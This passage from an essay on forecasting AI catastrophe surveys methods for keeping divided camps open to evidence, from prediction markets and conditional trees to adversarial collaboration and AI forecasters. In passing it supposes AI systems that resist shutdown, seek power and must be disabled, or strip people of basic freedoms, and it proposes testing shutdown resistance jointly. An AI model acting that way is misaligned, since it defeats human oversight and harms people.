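|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
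| As above, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, for experts who share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Yager's rule counts conflict between experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left. Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15 and 20 percent into 4.2 percent, lower than either, because it treats 50 percent as the starting point and so counts both estimates as evidence against catastrophe. If the experts had started from a shared base rate of 1 percent, combining their separate evidence would give about 81 percent. The result therefore depends on the assumed base rate, as it does with extremizing. Lohn concedes that having to choose among rules that sometimes give strange results is an important shortcoming.

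A range is also harder to score than a probability, because the Brier score needs one number. No single outcome can contradict a forecaster who says "between 3 and 32 percent", and one who always says "between 0 and 100" will never be wrong. If many similar events were given a range of 3 to 32 percent and half of them happened, we would know the range was bad, but nobody will see many AI catastrophes. A closed camp could also assign every inconvenient fact to ignorance and leave the rest of its view unchanged. Lohn answers that the main aim is to describe risk more clearly, not to be more accurate, though he admits that people have had less practice at calibrating such judgements. His two questions are a poor replacement for the probability, but they seem worth asking alongside it because the answers can show what a disagreement is about.

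### Whether markets escape the problem

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price works as a pooled forecast. Nobody chooses the participants, and a trader who trades only to please friends can lose money.

A market price is still an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by wealth, if all traders stake the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. With 11 sceptics at 0.12 percent and 11 equally rich concerned people at 20 percent, the price is about 10 percent, the same as the simple average. If the concerned people had three times as much money, it would be about 15 percent. The advantage of a market is that traders who keep being right gain money, so their forecasts count for more later. But this requires many questions that resolve soon, and the camps' main dispute provides few.

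Prediction markets also need someone to judge the outcome. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the contract required. A contract on "general intelligence" could cause a worse dispute.

The markets on OpenAI leave the definition of AGI to the company. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of Kalshi's market, lists OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives Polymarket's rule, under which an announcement by an official representative is enough. These traders are forecasting OpenAI's public statements, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in what it says.

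It can be unclear even whether OpenAI has declared AGI. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, argued that this was a claim about history, not an official declaration that OpenAI had built AGI. A trader who had bet on "yes" might well disagree. Struct's page for the market showed only 504 traders and about $78,000 in total trades, so a few determined people could have moved the price.

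Prediction markets work worst on the question of catastrophe itself. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 trades at 10 cents. A sceptic who thinks the true chance is 0.12 percent can buy the opposite contract for 90 cents and will almost certainly collect a dollar, but only after 74 years. That is a return of about 0.14 percent a year, less than a savings account would pay. A concerned person who thinks the price should be 20 cents has even less reason to buy, because if the catastrophe happens there may be nobody left to pay or collect. The price could therefore stay at 10 cents for decades even if neither camp believes it is right.

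## Methods that keep a forecast open to evidence

Markets and pooling formulas take people's forecasts as they are, while other methods try to change how people form and revise them. Each of these other methods addresses a different cause of closure. Few have been properly tested, and even fewer on questions about AI.

### Writing down the update in advance

People can usually explain away a result they did not expect, but this is much harder if they have already written down what they would forecast after each possible outcome. They can check those forecasts right away using the averaging rule, under which the forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to today's forecast.

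Suppose an analyst gives a 30 percent chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. As a milestone, the analyst picks the share of American work hours assisted by AI at the end of 2028. LEAP's experts expected that share to reach 18 percent by 2030.

| Share of work hours | Chance of this outcome | Forecast afterwards, first attempt | Forecast afterwards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
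| 10 to 20% | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Over 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 34.75% | 30% |

The numbers in the first attempt average nearly 35 percent, which contradicts the 30 percent the analyst reports today. The analyst had planned to raise the forecast by 20 points if adoption was fast but to lower it by only 5 if adoption was slow. Raising today's forecast to 35 would remove the contradiction. The analyst instead decides that slow adoption should lower the forecast more than planned, and reduces two of the numbers.

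The corrected list also implies how strong the evidence would be. If *H* is the claim and *E* the outcome, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(E \mid H) = \frac{P(E)\,P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}$$

The chance of a share above 20 percent is therefore 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.30, or 50 percent, if the claim is true, and 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.70, or about 21 percent, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3. An analyst who finds this ratio too strong or too weak should revise the list.

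Writing down the ratio as well as the forecasts is useful because other news will arrive before the end of 2028. If unrelated events have lowered the analyst's forecast to 20 percent by then, fast adoption should raise it to about 37 percent, not 50, and an analyst who raised it only to 22 percent would have to explain why.

Tetlock asked experts on world politics to say in advance how much they would revise their views depending on what happened. Those whose forecasts failed mostly revised their views less than they had said they would. Writing down such a commitment doesn't ensure that people keep it, but it lets others check whether they have.

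The commitments themselves may also be poor. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt ran an online experiment using a standard puzzle in which people see a ball and judge which of two urns it came from. Thinking through the possible draws in advance led people away from Bayes' rule, partly because an imagined ball seemed less informative than a real one. If Aina and colleagues are right, the updates people write down in advance will tend to be too small. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration made a similar mistake when they expected new AI policies to barely affect their forecasts. Forecasters would therefore do better to treat a written commitment as the minimum they should update.

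### Choosing results that would change someone's mind

Committing in advance to update on a result is of little use if that result would barely change anyone's forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would change forecasts more. It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially, each at least 10 percent likely given the events before it. Their answers form a tree of conditional forecasts. For example, someone at 5 percent might go to 10 if one warning sign appeared by 2030, and to 20 if a worse one followed by 2050.

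The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will take basic freedoms from many people, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. They did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Each score below gives a question's value as a percentage of the value of an oracle that revealed whether extinction would happen, the measure Rosenberg and colleagues also used.

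| Question | Where it came from | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take basic freedoms from many people | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| OpenAI's "superalignment" project succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
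| A computer passes the Turing test in Ray Kurzweil's bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. About 40 percent of the interview questions concerned alignment or concrete harms, compared with 19 percent of the platforms' questions. Nearly half of the platforms' questions were about how fast AI would progress.

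That is a low bar, since the platforms choose questions that people enjoy forecasting, not questions that reveal much about extinction. The top question has a drawback as a warning sign, because it would resolve "yes" only after a great many people had died. The ratings came from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. The questions came mostly from worried experts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent and only one put it below 1 percent.

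The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and suggest that AI models could write or filter the questions. In August 2024, Metaculus opened four of the most informative questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), each paired with the question about extinction. The important check is whether people update as they said they would once the 2030 questions resolve.

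### Looking for a shared crux

Two people can also look for a decisive question without a researcher, using a procedure that Sabien describes in *Double Crux* and that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, teaches at its workshops. They agree on exactly what they disagree about, and each works out what would change their own mind. They then compare answers to find a double crux, a statement that they disagree about and that could change either person's mind.

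In Sabien's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms might both accept that schools should have them if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. They have then succeeded, even though they still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, because they agree on both conditions and can look for evidence. The procedure counters debaters' habit of hiding the weak points in their own case and attacking whatever looks weakest in the other person's.

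Keeping a forecast open to evidence also requires some trust. Sabien asks people to assume that opponents argue in good faith, and defends this with the analogy of a bag of marbles, 70 percent of them black. Someone who guesses black every time is wrong 30 percent of the time, while someone who guesses black 70 percent of the time and white the rest is wrong 42 percent of the time. But this applies only when people know nothing else about the next marble, so it doesn't cover an opponent they have watched misquote sources for years.

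Sabien acknowledges that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", so the case for it rests on the experience of people who like it. The 2023 collaboration suggests that shared cruxes are rare in the AI dispute. A solution to alignment, for example, would have changed the views of only the concerned group. A reader of Sabien's chapter commented that people who knew no medicine had searched their own beliefs for the crux of a dispute much like one over whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when they would have done better to open a textbook. Two people arguing about whether an AI system would resist shutdown can make the same mistake, since researchers can test that question experimentally.

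### Designing a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree run a test together. Because they choose the method before anyone knows the result, neither side can easily dismiss the result as the product of a rigged design. The collaboration also counters selective scrutiny, because the people most eager to find faults have to look for them at the start.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Ten of them (about 34 percent) said that beliefs had shifted, seven (24 percent) said they had not, and twelve (41 percent) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said that the work had shown when each side's theory held, while others thought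 it wrong to ask about scientists' opinions.

None of the 29 respondents said that the results favoured the opponent. When they reported a change of mind, they said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. They can't all be right, which suggests that motivated reasoning persists even here. People whose theories did badly may also have been less likely to reply.

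Respondents found these projects harder than ordinary research, mainly because both sides had to agree on every choice of method. But open conflict was rare, and nobody rated the work as lower in quality than their other projects. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. Many recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, and some arbiters moved the two sides into separate email threads to negotiate.

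These answers probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey missed those who gave up. Clark and Tetlock had recommended adversarial collaboration in print before they studied it. The survey also recorded what people remembered about their beliefs, not forecasts they made before and after their projects.

The participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their forecasts, but they had no new experiment to run and could only offer each other existing evidence. A joint test of current AI systems would be closer to the scientists' projects. Sceptics and concerned researchers could agree on what would count as an AI resisting shutdown, have a neutral group run the trials, and record beforehand how much each result should change their forecasts.

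Isch and colleagues suggest that when a theory's leading supporters don't take part, organisers should recruit people who agree with the theory but have less invested in it. In the AI dispute, that would mean recruiting a doctoral student from each camp instead of its best-known authors, who have the most to lose by changing their minds.

### Training, teams and accountability

Some closure comes from poor habits that have nothing to do with camps, such as ignoring how often similar events have happened. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, ran the largest experiments on correcting these habits. Between 2011 and 2015 it recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament to forecast world events, sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, and randomly assigned them to different conditions.

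Training that took less than an hour taught volunteers to look for base rates, average several estimates and learn from their errors. It improved their Brier scores by between 6 and 11 percent in each of four years, compared with untrained volunteers. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness also tended to be more accurate, as did those who revised their forecasts often and in small steps. These last two findings are correlations, so they don't show that a stubborn person would forecast better after being told to revise more.

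In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers who forecast in teams beat those who worked alone. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment calls this the strongest evidence it knows of from randomised trials, though it sells the forecasts of such teams. The project assigned people to teams at random, but members of a team drawn from one AI camp would have read the same essays, so they would have fewer of each other's errors to correct.

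The questions in that tournament also resolved quickly enough for people to learn from their scores. The superforecasters of 2022 had outstanding records on such questions, yet their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI still ended up at an eighth of the experts' estimate. Training can correct bad habits, but two careful people can still disagree about which past events to compare an AI catastrophe with.

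People also think differently when they expect to justify themselves, though not always better. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that people tended to think more self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When they knew the audience's views, they often drifted towards them, and when they had already committed themselves, they tended to defend what they had said. Well-known figures in both AI camps usually face both problems, because they have published their opinions and their audiences share them.

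### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 against the outcome until 2100. Reciprocal scoring is a substitute that rewards forecasters for closely predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate answers. If several teams can't communicate and each expects the others to aim for the truth, the true answer is the most natural one for them all to choose.

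In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the events themselves and be scored in the ordinary way. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring for existential risks, where forecasters could also predict which explanations and policies their peers would judge most valuable.

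The method depends on forecasters believing that the others are looking for the truth, and the AI camps doubt this about each other. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12 percent has to predict the median of the concerned group, which is 20 percent. Under a squared-error rule, answering 0.12 percent loses about 0.04 points and answering 20 percent loses nothing. The sceptic's best answer is therefore 20 percent, which reveals nothing about what the sceptic believes. Organisers can avoid this by mixing the camps within each group and not saying who is in it, but each answer will still depend partly on a guess about the mixture.

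The method may be more useful as a test of how well people know their opponents. In the 2022 tournament, which rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. Scoring those predictions would show them the mistake within weeks. It might not change their view of AI, but they could no longer assume that most informed people shared it.

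### Anonymous rounds, trusted judges and bets

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s, is meant to remove social pressure. Panel members give their estimates and reasons anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, and they estimate again over several rounds. Because of the anonymity, members can contradict a famous colleague or change their minds without doing so publicly.

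In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on the Delphi method, most of them on short-term forecasts or factual estimates. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. There was no consistent evidence that they did better than other structured methods.

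In a divided panel, the median can mislead, because replacing one panellist can move it from one camp's range to the other's. Anyone who moved towards the median would be responding to who was chosen for the panel, so a facilitator should show the whole spread of estimates. Anonymity may not last long, since people who argue about AI can often recognise a camp from its vocabulary.

Neutral judges matter because people can escape a forecast by disputing the ruling. A computer checked the Riemann proof, but few questions about AI can be settled that way. The nearest substitute is a panel in which each camp names one judge and those two choose a third. The judges rule on a few invented cases before the real one comes up, and if they disagree, the forecast's wording needs more work.

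Bets add a penalty for being wrong and a record that is hard to deny. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of Caplan's economics exams by the end of January 2029. ChatGPT had just received a D on one. Less than three months later GPT-4 received an A on the same exam, and Caplan said publicly that he now expected to lose. The deadline is still two years away, but the bet has already led him to revise his forecast. He had chosen the test and marked it himself, so he couldn't dismiss the result as lenient marking.

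Bets on catastrophe are harder to arrange, because someone who correctly predicts the end of the world can't collect. In 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by paying the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. A worried person who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no reason to accept such terms, since the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. The terms also show little about Caplan's own view, because if he could have earned 2 percent above inflation elsewhere, the deal suited him at any probability of disaster below about 35 percent.

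A famous bet can also be uninformative. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a $20,000 bet, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, it must hold a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's. The result will be some evidence of who understood the technology, but the eight superforecasters who rated the bet for McCaslin and colleagues thought it would hardly affect their forecasts of extinction.

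### AI systems as mediators

An AI system can do some of the tedious work of these methods. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help settle a dispute between psychologists about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when those faces belong to a minority in the viewers' own community.

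The models extracted each side's claims from its writings, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments to test them. The researchers improved the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments. People overestimated the share of minority faces, more so when the faces belonged to a local minority. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so they can't tell how much the AI contributed. New data may explain most of the result. They suggest that an AI can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That is plausible in a dispute about faces, where the AI's maker has no stake.

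An AI model that mediated the dispute about AI risk would come from a company with a lot at stake. The sides could reduce this problem by using several models from rival companies and letting each side correct the summary of its own position, as participants did for each other in the 2023 collaboration. A model can also talk to thousands of people separately, as in the experiment on conspiracy beliefs. But people find a model less persuasive when they think it leans towards one side, and both camps could easily think so here.

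### AI systems as outside forecasters

An AI system could also serve as a forecaster from outside the camps. When *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the superforecasters were clearly ahead. In October 2025 they still led the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically level with them. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The test compares today's systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. This requires a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable each year, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn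 2026.

Metaculus, which has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions, found much the same result that summer for a team of the ten best systems. But Wilson reports that the combined forecast of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points a question. Adding more AI forecasters made the combined forecast worse because most of them were not very good.

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely revised their forecasts, though discussion and revision are central to how they normally work. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Forecasts copied from the market add no independent evidence, even if they are accurate.

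*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard with the market prices they had been given. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better, including the superforecasters' median. The finding is therefore not a reason to trust human forecasters over AI. It suggests that the market questions on this test mostly measure how little a forecaster's changes worsen the price.

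More important for the AI dispute, these systems are weaker at conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of one event given another, which the camps need for advance commitments and conditional trees. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested such forecasts about a year earlier and that the AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters.

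Researchers at the institute are also testing causal forecasts, which estimate how one event would affect another. They use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do with the real world.

Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

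### Whether either camp would trust an AI forecaster

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, belongs to a movement working for a treaty in which the United States and China would slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked AI forecasters from two companies, FutureSearch and Preseen, how likely such a treaty was. Their estimates were 1 percent and 2.2 percent.

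Alexander did not give up hope. He reasoned that these systems had not proved reliable on strange, long-term questions, and that specialists, including people from his own movement, had beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. Both points are fair. But he noticed he had just predicted that other people would stubbornly refuse to trust AI forecasters, and wrote, "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview."

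Readers can decide how much weight to give an AI forecaster's answer before they ask for it. A reader who decides to give it as much weight as a well-informed friend's opinion then has to do so whatever the answer is. A reader who gives it no weight should not quote it when it agrees with them.

Sceptics also have reasons to distrust AI forecasters. Those who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view expect AI to match human forecasters but not surpass them, so they would see no reason to prefer it to a good human panel. They could dismiss a high probability of catastrophe by saying that the AI had learned it from the writings of worried people, while concerned people could dismiss a low one by saying that its maker had trained it to reassure. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI forecast changes the mind of either camp.

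De Neufville's change of mind about AI forecasters suggests how they might earn both camps' trust. He had watched them compete on public questions that resolved within months, and by August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in one Metaculus tournament. The two camps could choose similar questions about AI together and track how well the systems forecast them. The systems have forecast AI poorly so far, so both camps have good reason to wait for those results before trusting them.

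### Which causes have a remedy

These methods have had very different amounts of testing:

| Cause of closure | Method | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor habits with probability | Short training | Four years of randomised trials on world events |
| Pressure to agree with people in the room | Delphi rounds | Many small experiments, mostly on other subjects |
| Having no score until the distant future | Reciprocal scoring | One randomised comparison |
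| Arguing about results that would change nobody's mind | Conditional trees | Quick ratings by eight superforecasters |
| Reinterpreting a result afterwards | Advance commitment, bets | Tetlock's experts, who broke their commitments |
| Selective scrutiny of the other side's studies | Adversarial collaboration | Participants' own recollections |

The causes of closure most specific to divided camps have no tested remedy. One is that people learn from their own side to distrust whatever outsiders say. Neutral judges and AI mediators might help, but only if the camp accepts them as neutral, which its members have learned not to do. Derek Black's case suggests that friendship with an outsider can overcome this distrust, but no one has developed this into a method and tested it on a group.

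Selection also limits these methods. If people join a camp because they already agree with it and leave when they change their minds, better habits among the members won't change what the camp as a whole appears to believe. Researchers would have to follow the people who leave, and none of these methods includes that.

No one has tested a way to make it easier for people to change their minds in public. Anonymity protects a panellist for a few rounds, but people who have written books and raised money based on a forecast can't revise it anonymously. Funders could test one approach by choosing researchers at random from qualified applicants, giving them several years of support that doesn't depend on their conclusions, and checking whether they revise their published forecasts more often than the applicants who weren't chosen.

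Some of the gap between forecasts comes from different starting assumptions about how often the world changes abruptly. Two people can train in forecasting, agree in advance how far each result should move them, bet and collaborate, and still differ by a factor of ten because one reasons from past technologies and the other from extinct species. Each new result should move both of them by the agreed amount, and the gap will close only as fast as the evidence arrives.
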